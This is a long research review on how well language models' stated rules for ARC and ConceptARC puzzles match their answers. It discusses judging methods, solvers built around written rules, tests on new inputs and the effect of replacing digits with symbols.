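These contradictions limit how far a reader can rely on a stated rule. A rule may describe the answer given with it fairly well but still be a poor guide to what the model will do when asked about the same puzzle in another way. The contradictions do not directly undermine the alignment figures, because each task took place in a new conversation where the model could not see its program. Some of them may also be slips, since most of the models ran at low effort.

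### Solvers that have to use their stated rules

Another response to the problem is to build a system in which the stated rule does the work. Jeremy Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), describes a solver that evolves instructions in plain English. It uses Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as follows:

1. Grok-4 looks at a puzzle and writes 30 candidate sets of instructions for turning an input into an output.
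2. For each set, a separate run of Grok-4, called a sub-agent, applies the instructions to the demonstrations. It treats each demonstration's input as if it were the test and produces an output grid.
3. The solver scores the instructions by how many demonstrations they get right, with partial credit for the share of correct cells.
4. If no instructions are perfect, the solver takes the best five and has the model revise each one separately. The model sees the grids that the instructions produced, the correct grids, and a marked-up comparison of the two.
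5. If there is still no perfect set, the solver puts the five highest-scoring sets into one prompt and asks for five new ones that combine their strengths.

The solver therefore tries at most 40 sets of instructions per puzzle. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 29.4%, beating the previous record of 25%. Current models score far higher, but we can still learn from its design.

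An ordinary model can state any rule next to its grid, because the rule is never tested. Berman's solver gives a low score to instructions that sound good but lead to wrong grids, and then discards them. Berman has over 100,000 traces that show why this filter is needed. In them, reasoning models produced obviously false instructions, for instance by claiming that an object was symmetrical when it was not.

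Even so, the English instructions alone do not determine the final grid. The sub-agent is a capable language model that can fill gaps in vague instructions with its own guesses. If it is also given the other demonstrations, it could infer the rule from them and succeed despite bad instructions. A stricter version would give the sub-agent only the instructions and one input, as Qiu and colleagues did when they had GPT-4 apply its own rules.

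Other solvers tie the answer to the rule more loosely. The system in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) detects patterns that recur in every demonstration and turns them into a hint, such as an instruction to fill every enclosed hole in the blue object with yellow. The final solver receives this hint along with the demonstrations and the test input, so it can ignore the hint and still answer correctly. In *PoTRE* (2026), one agent studies the demonstrations one at a time and must commit to a final rule. A second agent checks the rule against all the demonstrations and accepts or rejects it, and the two can then argue. This should catch many bad rules, but the second agent only judges the rule, whereas Berman's sub-agents have to apply it to produce grids.

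An answer follows its stated rule most closely when the rule is written as code. ConceptSIR, the solver Chen and colleagues built for ARCANA, first proposes real-world ideas that might explain a puzzle, such as melting ice or a clock. A language model turns each idea into a program, and the computer runs the program on the demonstrations. When a program fails, the model revises the code or tries a related idea. Chen and colleagues chose code because rules in ordinary language are "often ambiguous or internally inconsistent", which makes them hard to apply the same way each time. ConceptSIR solved 9 of 17 puzzles chosen mainly because models had struggled with them.

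Berman had moved in the opposite direction, away from code. His earlier solver wrote Python functions and scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, but he found that many ARC-AGI-2 rules would need long and brittle code. Chen and colleagues admit that some ARCANA rules are also hard to program. One puzzle requires recognising a cat's shape and recolouring its eyes, ears and tail, which takes one sentence to describe in English but a great deal of code. So some of the concepts in these puzzles are hardest to express in the forms of rule that leave the least room for interpretation.

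When a program produces the grid, anyone can read how the input became the output. This shows that the rule produced the answer, but the rule may still not be the intended one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a puzzle with a clock, where "rotate the pointer on the right dial" and "rotate the hour hand" both fit the demonstrations. ConceptSIR needs a separate step in which a model looks for the interpretation that people would find more natural. The program also doesn't show why the language model produced that rule.

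### Whether better rules go with better answers

If stated rules are a useful guide, models that state better rules should also do better at the task. In the text games of Zheng and colleagues, the correlation between the two across models was 0.54 overall. It was 0.72 for games about which item the player needs but only 0.36 for games about which steps to take and in what order, and the lower figure could be due to chance.

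This view is weakest where models, especially Gemini 3.1 Flash, stated almost none of the rule but still played fairly well. People who missed the rule, by contrast, generally could not play efficiently. For models, then, a good stated rule indicates success more reliably than a bad one indicates failure.

Zheng and colleagues also went beyond correlation by varying how many informative examples GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B received, from none to twice the number needed to pin down the rule. In several kinds of game, performance rose until the examples were sufficient and then levelled off, as one would expect if the models were inferring the rule, since extra examples add nothing once the rule is clear. In one kind of game, however, performance peaked while the examples were still insufficient and then fell. It tracked the success rate of a player who copies an item from the examples, so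 the models were probably copying in that game.

The link is far from perfect in people as well. When Chen and colleagues asked 80 students to solve ARCANA puzzles and describe the analogy behind each one, the correlation between a correct analogy and a correct grid was 0.39. Someone who sees the analogy can still make a mistake in the grid. Models showed a similar link, sometimes a strong one. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro always found the right analogy and got 67% of the answers right, while GPT-5.2 never found it and got none right.

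The similar link that *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* reports for image-based tasks rests on only four models, and another language model judged whether their written reasoning followed the true rule. The link says little by itself, but the study also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in several ways:

| Training | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49.7% |
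| Examples with answers only | 60.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning before the answer | 68.2% |
| Examples that include finding the rule, then reinforcement learning | 72.3% |

The researchers conclude that finding the correct rule leads directly to better performance, but the table supports a weaker claim. Reinforcement learning alone, which rewarded correct answers and the requested format without checking the rule, produced most of the improvement. Teaching the model to find the rule added about four points on average, and on some tasks the model did worse than with reinforcement learning alone.

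Still, the result is a useful contrast with that of Liu and colleagues, whose model learned to state rules almost perfectly while its answers fell to chance. They had trained it only to state rules. The image model learned to work out the rule and then give the answer in a single response, which may be why better rules went with better answers.

### Bubeck's reply to the critics

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks much of the case against AI reasoning is out of date. In Quanta Magazine, he dismissed the Apple results, which showed reasoning models' accuracy collapsing on seemingly simple problems. He said the problem is gone from GPT-5.5 onwards and that it would be interesting to revisit the results.

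The change between GPT-4o and o3 gives his reply some support. Anyone who concluded from the 2024 results that language models' explanations generally do not match their answers would have been wrong about o3 a year later. The other researchers the magazine interviewed also accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not apply to the latest products.

But the argument applies equally to the favourable evidence. The alignment figures come from o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also obsolete, and nobody appears to have published the same check for GPT-5.5 or later models. The newest OpenAI model in *PotARCin* is GPT-5.4, just before Bubeck's cut-off, so it is unclear whether the contradictions reported there persist in later models.

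Bubeck was also talking about whether models get the right answer, and a more capable model does not necessarily give better explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models gave steadily more informative explanations among the six Qwen 3 models they tested, and saw an upward trend in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family. But they found no clear trend among proprietary models, and giving models more reasoning effort made little difference.

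## How a stated rule is judged right or wrong

A computer can check a grid cell by cell, but someone has to judge the stated rule, for example by deciding whether a rule about the colour missing from the first row and column counts as picking out an object. Every figure for intended, unintended and incorrect rules depends on many such decisions. A stricter judge would find more mismatches between rules and grids. Knowing beforehand whether the grid is right may lead a judge to find fewer.

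Researchers have had people judge the stated rules and language models judge the reasoning traces. A third approach is to look for a program that would have produced the solver's grid, without using the solver's stated rule or reasoning.

### How far human raters agree

The Santa Fe team labelled the rules from 5,760 model answers by hand. One member assigned each label and a second then reviewed it, so the two judgments were not independent. To measure reliability, Beger and colleagues had four raters separately classify 192 rules. For each of 48 test inputs, there was one rule each from o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a person. On average, a pair of raters gave the same label 84.8% of the time.

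Two raters who labelled at random would also agree fairly often, because most rules are intended. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)*

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance, if each rater used every label as often as before but handed the labels out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The average kappa was 0.70, so we can work out the chance agreement from the two published figures:

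*p_e = (0.848 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.49*

A typical pair of raters agreed on 163 of the 192 rules. If both raters called 65% of rules intended, 20% unintended and 15% incorrect, they would agree by chance on 0.65² + 0.20² + 0.15², or about 49%, of the rules. Chance accounts for about 95 of the 163 agreements. Of the remaining 97 rules, the pair agreed on 68, or 70%.

Beger and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems fair. But a typical pair of raters still disagreed on about 15% of the rules, not much less than the 20.9% of o3's correct grids that came with unintended rules. The averages don't show which labels the raters confused. They probably confused intended and unintended rules most often, because a rater can check whether a rule is incorrect by working through the demonstrations.

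Two of o3's rules show how hard it can be to tell an intended rule from an unintended one. For a puzzle about the middle cell, o3 said to return the middle element of a list and gave a formula for its index. The team labelled this intended, even though it used programming terms. For a puzzle whose answer is one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 gave a long procedure for finding the shortest stretch that recreates the row when repeated. The team labelled this unintended and saw no relation to the intended concept, but another reader could reasonably say that this is what finding a repeating pattern means.

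Random slips by the raters would affect human and model rules alike, so they can't explain why unintended rules were at least five times as common for o3 as for people. A bias against the models could explain part of the gap, but it would have to be large to explain all of it. Beger and colleagues do not report hiding from the raters who wrote each rule, and the wording would often have revealed it, since people tend to describe shapes while models tend to describe cells. The team has published the rules with its labels, so outsiders can check the labels.

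### Asking the same model three times

Even a perfect rater can only label the rule that a model happened to state. Beger and colleagues ran 48 test inputs three times each, and their full results show how much the stated rule varies between runs. The inputs were the three from the first puzzle in each concept group.

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct grids, all runs | 74.3% | 61.1% | 68.8% |
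| Intended rules, all runs | 59.9% | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| Unintended rules, all runs | 31.7% | 19.4% | 36.4% |
| Grid right in all three runs or wrong in all three | 81.3% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Same rule label in all three runs | 54.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% |
| Same rule label in two runs, average | 68.1% | 66.0% | 70.9% |

The overall share of rules with each label (intended, unintended or incorrect) barely changed from run to run, but for nearly half of the test inputs, a model's stated rule got different labels in different runs.

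Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, gives a rough measure of how consistent o3's labels are between runs. If each label were drawn at random according to how often o3 received it overall, two runs would match about 47% of the time. They matched 68.1% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.4, compared with 0.70 for two people rating the same rule. Some of the changes between runs probably come from the raters, but most seem to come from the models.

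The shares can therefore support a claim about how often o3 states unintended rules, but a single answer to a puzzle is weak evidence that o3 lacks the intended rule for that puzzle. Beger and colleagues make the same point.

### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of rules takes a long time, but another model can do it instead. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, tests this on ConceptARC. One model tries to solve the puzzles, and a second model reads only the reasoning trace and scores how well the first understood the concept, regardless of whether the answer was right. Three passes over 160 puzzles gave 480 evaluations, and in 38% of them the score did not match whether the answer was right. The paper also reports 34% inconsistency across repeated attempts.

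The 38% combines correct answers from flawed reasoning with wrong answers despite sound understanding. The first kind suggests that grid scores are too high and the second that they are too low, so a combined total may not show which way the scores are off. In the Santa Fe data, mismatches occurred on 22.9% of test inputs for o3 with digits and 20.2% for Gemini with images. Nearly all of o3's mismatches were correct grids without an intended rule, while nearly all of Gemini's were wrong grids with an intended rule.

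The judge may also have weaknesses. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* finds systematic weaknesses in spatial reasoning, whereas Mondorf and colleagues, who scored grids on their new puzzles, found that models did comparatively well on spatial concepts and worse on concepts that involve comparing or counting objects. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, got 83% on Center and 33% on Count. Both findings may be right, since the solvers and puzzles differ, but the judge could also be marking spatial reasoning down because it has trouble following spatial descriptions. Comparing its scores with human labels on the same traces would help show whether it does.

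### How knowing the answer changes the verdict

Knowing whether an answer is right may decide how a judge rates the reasoning behind it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using 237 step-by-step solutions that three frontier models wrote to physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Of these solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step.

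Eight models then looked for errors, first without the correct answer and then with it. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the solutions the same but gave seven of the models a false answer and told them it was known to be correct.

| Solutions | Change in what the judge sees | Change in share flagged as containing an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer | Correct answer added | +29.9 points |
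| Right answer, false step | Correct answer added | −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0) |
| Wrong answer | Solution's own wrong answer replaces the correct one | −65.9 points |
| Sound | A different, wrong answer replaces the correct one | +58.0 points |

Knowing the correct answer helped the judges only when the solution's answer was wrong. They showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, but the sample is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

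Misleading the judges about which answers were correct gave stronger evidence. Judges who believed a wrong answer was correct missed many errors they had found without an answer to guide them. When they believed a right answer was wrong, they reported errors in sound solutions, and 83% of these new reports pointed to a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than to the conclusion. More capable judges were also affected. For example, Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it had no answer to compare, but 19% when it was told the wrong answer was right.

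A judge can do well on a standard accuracy score without checking the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues score a judge by averaging the share of faulty solutions it flags and the share of sound ones it passes. A judge that only compared answers would flag 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass all the sound ones, for a score of 0.89. The eight models they tested as judges averaged 0.80 when given the correct answer and 0.64 without it.

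If the same bias affects judges of ARC traces, a judge that knows the result will tend to approve the reasoning behind correct grids and find fault with the reasoning behind wrong ones. It will then undercount correct grids with wrong reasoning and wrong grids with correct reasoning. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* guards against this by scoring the trace alone. But a trace often contains the final grid, so a capable judge may solve the puzzle and check whether that grid is correct.

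In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a test to catch models that judge a solution only by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. They collected solutions to maths problems in which a step does not follow but the final answer is still valid, so these models will miss the flaw. They conclude that current training rewards models for reaching and confirming correct answers, but not for evaluating the reasons behind them.

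Judges can also be too lenient. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) finds that fluent reasoning leads weak judges to accept wrong answers, and that polished but misleading reasoning can fool strong ones. On ARC, a computer can check the answer grid, so this bias matters more when judging the rule, because a judge might take a confident, well-organised trace as a sign of understanding.

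People find reasoning traces hard to judge too. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, a rate similar to that of the Santa Fe raters. They agreed on which step was the first error only 43% of the time. The biggest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where the solver tries an idea and drops it. Traces on ARC puzzles contain a lot of it.

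A mismatch rate could depend heavily on how strictly a judge treats false steps. Of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, only two had an error that undermined the argument for the answer. In the other 22, the solver repaired the error, made it in a side remark, or made a slip that didn't affect the result. A strict judge would count all 24 as right answers from flawed reasoning, while a lenient one might count only the two.

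### Inferring a rule from the grid

LeGris and colleagues avoid having to judge words by starting from each wrong grid and editing programs to find one that produces it. The programs are built from a set of 160 operations designed for ARC, such as rotating a grid or finding its most common colour. For each wrong grid, the language model proposes 15 edits that change up to two, four or eight lines of a program. If the grid has ten or more cells, the search accepts a program whose output differs from it in up to two cells.

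In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd shape out red and the other shapes blue. The most common wrong answer from people matches what a program would produce if it coloured the rightmost shape red. This rule works on the first two demonstrations but not the third, so many people seem to have found a pattern early and not checked it against every demonstration. The researchers could suggest this explanation without asking anyone to describe a rule.

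Choosing something by the wrong feature was the most common mistake, accounting for 45% of the reproduced human errors on ARC's training puzzles. Across both public sets of puzzles, about 21% of the reproduced errors came from programs that fit only some of the demonstrations.

More than three quarters came from programs that fit none of the demonstrations. This is a little suspicious, because people could see the demonstrations the whole time and would not often adopt a rule that contradicts them all. Some people may have had a better rule but carried out only part of it. In other cases, the program may reproduce the person's grid without following the rule they had in mind.

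Different mistakes can produce the same grid. Suppose a 3 by 3 square should change colour but its centre does not. The solver may have recoloured only the background cells around the centre, or may have drawn the outline and forgotten to fill it in. LeGris and colleagues tested for this problem with 148 artificial errors whose programs they knew. With enough edits allowed, the search found a program that reproduced the grid in all but one case. However, it found the original program only about two thirds of the time. For human errors, the search typically found two different programs per grid.

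A researcher could compare these programs with stated rules as follows:

1. Take a wrong grid that came with a stated rule, and search for programs that produce the grid without using the rule.
2. Run those programs on the demonstrations to see which ones fit them all.
3. Check whether the stated rule describes any of the programs.

If a model's stated rule is to choose the rightmost shape and the search finds the same rule, the grid supports the model's account. If the stated rule is to choose the odd one out but the only program found picks the rightmost shape, the account is probably wrong, and the program is evidence of the rule the model used instead.

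Nobody appears to have run both methods on the same answers yet, and their results so far differ widely. The Santa Fe team found an unintended rule behind 52% of o3's wrong grids. LeGris and colleagues found a program that fits every demonstration for at most 6.7% of the errors they could reproduce from any model. The models and puzzles differ, and the program search replaces lines without adding any, so it will tend to miss long procedures like o3's. Such a comparison would show how much of the gap comes from the methods. It would be feasible on ConceptARC, because Mondorf and colleagues have written programs that reproduce the correct outputs of all the original puzzles, though they use a different set of operations.

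The method is of little use for correct grids, which are the Santa Fe group's main concern. The search would return the correct program even if the solver had used a shortcut that gives the same grid. Distinguishing the shortcut from the correct program requires test inputs on which they give different answers.

### What makes a rule the intended one

A puzzle in ConceptARC's Order group has a misplaced cell in one of its demonstrations. The designers' rule fails on that demonstration, so the rule is incorrect under a literal reading of the Santa Fe definitions. Leaving the puzzle out hardly changes the scores, but the puzzle shows that "intended" refers to what the designers had in mind and not just to the grids.

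Other people can usually tell which rule a puzzle's creator intended. Mondorf and colleagues first corrected the 6.2% of their 1,600 new puzzles that had an inconsistent rule or ambiguous demonstrations. An independent annotator then matched each puzzle to one of the 16 concepts and chose the intended one 96.75% of the time. On the original puzzles, at least one person stated an intended rule for 476 of the 480 test inputs.

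Deciding whether a stated rule uses the concept is harder. A rater could split the rule into parts, as Mondorf and colleagues do when they generate puzzles. Each of their programs has a selector, which picks out objects or areas, and an action, which changes them. The concept is in the selector for a puzzle about inside and outside, but in the action for a puzzle about counting. The rater could then identify which part of a rule differs from the intended one. For example, if a rule recolours the right cells but selects them because their colour has the highest number, its action is right and its selector is wrong.

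This still leaves open whether two selectors that always pick the same cells count as the same. Gemini's rule for inside and outside, which checks for a connection to the edge of the grid, would agree with the intended rule on most new grids. Someone who wants to predict a model's answers could reasonably count it as intended, while someone who wants to know whether the model thinks in terms of containment could reasonably refuse. The Santa Fe labels don't count such rules as intended, which suits a study of humanlike abstraction.

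When several rules fit the demonstrations, the usual tie-breaker is simplicity. The principle of minimum description length makes this precise. It says to choose the rule *R* that minimises

*L(R) + L(D | R)*

where *L(R)* is the length of the rule and *L(D | R)* is the length of the corrections needed to get the demonstrations *D* right. If a rule fits perfectly, the second term is zero, so among rules that fit perfectly the shortest one wins.

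Some evidence suggests that this principle picks out the rules that designers intend. According to ARC Prize, CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and colleagues based on minimum description length, solves about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. It trains only on the puzzle it is solving, so it cannot have learned designers' habits from other puzzles.

But the length of a rule depends on the language used to write it. In code that works on digits, "take the largest number" is a short rule, while a rule about the shape at the bottom of a pile is much longer, because the code has to find the shapes and work out which one covers which. For a person looking at a picture, the rule about the pile is at least as simple as the one about the largest number. Some of the models' unintended rules may therefore be the simplest ones available in the format they received.

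Chollet's version of the principle deals with this by specifying the concepts that rules are built from. As Beger and colleagues describe it, the better rule is a simple combination of core knowledge, meaning objects, numbers and basic geometry. This is a sensible standard for a test of humanlike reasoning, but it defines the right answer from a human point of view.

Simplicity also helps only in choosing between rules that fit the demonstrations equally well. On ARC's training puzzles, the programs that LeGris and colleagues inferred from people's wrong answers were on average 19% shorter than the correct programs, compared with only 5% shorter for programs inferred from correct answers. People often seem to go wrong by settling for a rule too simple to fit all the demonstrations.

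### What each method can detect

| Method | Can detect | Cannot detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People label the stated rule | A rule that fails on a demonstration or relies on a different concept | Whether the rule produced the grid |
| People label rules from repeated runs | Whether a model states the same kind of rule each time | Why the rule changes |
| A model scores the reasoning trace | Apparent flaws in far more traces than people could read | Flaws behind a correct answer, at least reliably |
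| A search infers programs from wrong grids | A rule that could have produced the grid, whatever the model stated | Shortcuts behind correct grids, or which of several matching programs the solver used |

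## Whether a wrong rule leads to failure on new inputs

An unintended rule fits every demonstration, so researchers can detect it only with a test input where it gives the wrong grid. ARC puzzles usually have one test input, and ConceptARC puzzles have three. If models often rely on unintended rules, adding test inputs should reveal more failures.

Researchers have tested models on new inputs by generating new examples of old puzzles, replacing the symbols in the grids, and following models from one level of a game to the next. Models often fail these tests, but a wrong rule is only one possible reason.

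### How far luck can carry a wrong rule

Some puzzles leave only two plausible outputs, such as a line along the top or a line down the side. A solver that picks one at random for each test input gets one input right half the time, all three of three inputs right 12.5% of the time, and all ten of ten right about 0.1% of the time. ARC scoring commonly allows two attempts at each input, so the solver could submit both outputs and always pass.

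Lucky guesses can make up a large share of the puzzles a model seems to have solved. Suppose a model has the right rule for half of the puzzles and guesses between two outputs on the rest. With one attempt at one test input, a third of its solved puzzles are lucky guesses. The share falls to one in nine with three test inputs, and to about one in a thousand with ten.

In Beger and colleagues' ConceptARC data, o3's grid was right 55% of the time when its rule was unintended, only slightly better than a coin flip, and 96% of the time when its rule was intended. The table shows what such rates would mean over several inputs if success on each were independent.

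| Chance of success on one input | Three out of three | Ten out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing between two outputs) | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 55% (o3 with an unintended rule) | 17% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 96% (o3 with an intended rule) | 88% | 66% |

Testing a rule on ten inputs separates good rules from bad ones much better than testing it on one. But a solver that gets each input right 96% of the time would still miss at least one of the ten on about a third of its puzzles, so a miss does not prove that the rule was wrong.

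Extra inputs also reveal a wrong rule only if it gives a different answer from the correct rule on some of them. Claude's density rule for finding the bottom shape worked on all of its puzzle's test inputs, and it would work on a hundred more if none of them had a sparse shape, such as a plus sign, on top.

### A hundred new examples of each solved puzzle

Lee and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024. They took the 83 ARC training puzzles that GPT-4o had solved at least once in five tries and used a program called RE-ARC to generate 100 new test examples for each. A model that had found a puzzle's rule should have solved nearly all of its new examples.

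GPT-4o scored below 10% on 57.8% of the puzzles and reached 60% on only eight. Those eight involved simple operations such as mirroring, mapping one colour to another, or copying part of a grid. GPT-4o got none of the new examples right on the 17 puzzles that combined two or more kinds of core knowledge, such as objects and counting.

Luck may explain some of this, as may the memorised answers that Lee and colleagues suspected. A solver that guesses between two outputs would be right at least once in five tries 97% of the time, so "solved at least once" is a weak standard.

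The new examples were also sometimes unfair. *PotARCin* describes a puzzle with 3 by 3 grids in which each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. RE-ARC also produces grids of other widths. It divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. This rule fits the demonstrations, but a solver who has seen only 3 by 3 grids has little reason to expect it.

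*PotARCin* tested models' programs on RE-ARC examples, and only about 3% passed, far fewer than on examples close to the demonstrations. A program had to get every example right to pass, so this figure is not comparable with GPT-4o's scores. Still, a model could have the intended rule and do badly on RE-ARC, so the 57.8% probably overstates how often GPT-4o had the wrong rule.

Bad rules probably don't explain all of the failures either. Lee and colleagues' check failed 35 of the 83 explanations, but GPT-4o scored below 10% on new examples for about 48 of the puzzles, so for at least 13 or so of these its explanation could have worked on the original test input. A direct test would compare scores on new examples between the 35 puzzles whose explanations failed the check and the 48 whose explanations passed, but Lee and colleagues report the two results separately.

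### GPT-5.4 on puzzles it had already passed

*PotARCin* includes a similar experiment with a much newer model and fairer examples. The team chose 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five of the benchmark's tests, by writing the rule as a program and using it correctly in four other ways. They excluded puzzles with trivial rules, such as a single rotation. They then tested the model on ten new versions of each puzzle.

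GPT-5.4 failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 puzzles. On 11 of those 15, it failed within the first two new versions. But when the team ran the model's original programs on up to 10,000 new examples each, none failed.

GPT-5.4 could write a rule that worked on thousands of inputs and still make mistakes when it applied the rule itself. These mistakes look more like careless execution than the result of a wrong rule, especially since the model ran at low reasoning effort.

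Two further results support this reading. Across all five models in the study, the team looked at cases where a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test of the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The wrong answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time, so most of these mistakes did not come from following the rule in the program. (The model may still have worked from a different rule in the other tests.)

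The team also asked GPT-5.4 the same questions repeatedly. The model failed at least once in 20.2% of cases when given one kind of test five times, compared with 25.5% when given each of the five kinds once. Much of the inconsistency therefore appears even when the question stays the same. Researchers who test a model once on the old input and once on a new one could easily mistake this variation for a failure to generalise.

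### Ten test inputs per puzzle

ConceptARC-100, which Mondorf and colleagues released in November 2026, lets researchers study such failures on a larger scale. Its 1,600 puzzles each have three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the inputs right on average. It got at least one input right on 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten right on only 23.2%.

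The table compares this with what three simple accounts would predict for a model with the same average.

| | All ten right | Some right | None right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.2% | 70.0% | 6.8% |
| Errors fall independently on all inputs | 1.1% | 98.9% | under 0.01% |
| The model either has a perfect rule or gets nothing right | 63.5% | 0% | 36.5% |
| The model has the right rule for 71% of puzzles and slips on 11% of their inputs | 23.2% | 47.8% | 29.0% |

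If errors were independent, Qwen would get all ten right only about 1.1% of the time (0.635^10 ≈ 0.011). The actual rate is about 20 times higher. Success therefore clusters by puzzle, which would happen if the model had a good rule for some puzzles and a poor one for others, or if some puzzles were easier.

The last row is a simple version of careless execution. It can match both the average and the share of puzzles with all ten inputs right, but it predicts that Qwen would get no inputs right on 29% of the puzzles, when the actual figure is 6.8%.

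Partial or unintended rules would explain well why the model solves some of a puzzle's test inputs and fails others, because such rules work only on some inputs. The model may also find the right rule on some tries and miss it on others. It answered each test input separately, so it had to infer the rule again each time, and models' stated rules often change between runs.

Careless execution could also explain all three figures if the error rate varies enough between puzzles. The model may have the right rule for nearly every puzzle but make mistakes in applying it, rarely on easy grids and very often on complicated ones. The grids alone therefore can't show which explanation is right.

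Badly made puzzles probably explain few of the failures. Mondorf and colleagues had all 1,600 puzzles checked again after corrections, and the second check found only four invalid ones. For 68.9% of the puzzles, at least one of the models solved each of the ten inputs, so many of the puzzles that Qwen failed were solvable.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained Vision ARC, a small image-based solver that writes no text, on the new puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the inputs, and it solved all ten inputs for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations, those figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%, higher than those of any language model they tested. More demonstrations rule out more wrong rules, so the improvement suggests that Vision ARC had been learning partial rules. But the extra demonstrations also gave the network more practice at drawing the grids.

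The same experiment would be informative for a language model, which could read 24 demonstrations without any training. If the model fails because it has inferred only partial rules, the extra demonstrations should sharply increase the share of puzzles where it gets all ten right. They should help much less if it already has the rule but makes mistakes applying it.

A more direct test would use stated rules:

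1. Collect a model's rules for the original ConceptARC puzzles and label them as intended, unintended or incorrect.
2. Use Mondorf and colleagues' programs for those puzzles to generate new inputs.
3. Keep the inputs on which the stated rule and the intended rule give different grids, and see which grid the model produces.

Nobody appears to have checked whether a model's wrong grids on new inputs are the ones its unintended rule predicts. This check would distinguish a model that follows the rule, which should produce those particular grids, from a careless model, which should make errors of many kinds.

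### What the models represent

Qwen's internal activations reflect what happens to the objects more than the intended concept, which gives some reason to expect partial rules. Mondorf and colleagues made the same comparison for two more properties and for Vision ARC. The table shows how often puzzles that share a property had more similar internal representations than puzzles that do not (chance is 50%).

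| Shared property | Qwen3.5-27B | Vision ARC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation (what happens to the objects) | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Intended concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout (how the input grid is arranged) | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector (which objects it happens to) | 57.7% | 54.8% |

*The figures for Qwen come from the layer where the operation had the strongest effect.*

Qwen grouped puzzles mainly by layout in its early layers, and the operation became more important in later ones. This pattern does not seem to arise only because puzzles with the same operation look alike. When the researchers compared only puzzles with similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells, the figure for operations fell slightly, from 73.4% to 71.6%.

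Vision ARC grouped together puzzles that colour objects in a checkerboard pattern, even when the designers had built them around different concepts. A language model that is more confident in the operation than in the selector might get only some of a puzzle's ten inputs right, as Qwen did on 70% of the puzzles.

To find out whether models use these representations to answer, Mondorf and colleagues suggest moving a puzzle's activations towards a cluster and checking whether the model then applies that cluster's operation. Examining the incorrect grids would also help. If they mostly show the right operation in the wrong place, poor selection is a likely cause.

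### Symbols in place of digits

A solver that reasons about shapes and positions should do as well with any ten symbols as with digits. Beger and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit in the demonstrations and test inputs with a symbol (for example, 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark). They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version, at medium reasoning effort.

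| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

On ARC-AGI-1, the drop was much larger than the difference of about four points between runs of the same version. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 lost between a quarter and two fifths of its score.

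Beger and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have overfitted to digits through training on ARC puzzles, and may be using numerical shortcuts. These are different problems. A shortcut such as "take the largest number" stops working when the numbers are removed, but a model that has practised on many ARC puzzles in digits may have good rules and just be better at handling the familiar format.

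Some models have likely practiced on similar puzzles. *PotARCin* cites reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* warns of new forms of benchmark contamination.

A rival explanation is that unfamiliar symbols are harder to process. Punctuation marks have other uses in text and code, which could interfere with how the model reads the puzzle. The software that splits text into tokens may also join neighbouring marks, making columns harder to track.

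Some earlier evidence suggests that symbols are not much harder in themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) includes tests on digit matrices, small puzzles in which the solver fills in a blank. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, apart from a small drop on logic problems. It also made little difference to people, except on problems with three rules. Moving the blank to another position substantially lowered both models' performance but made no significant difference to people's.

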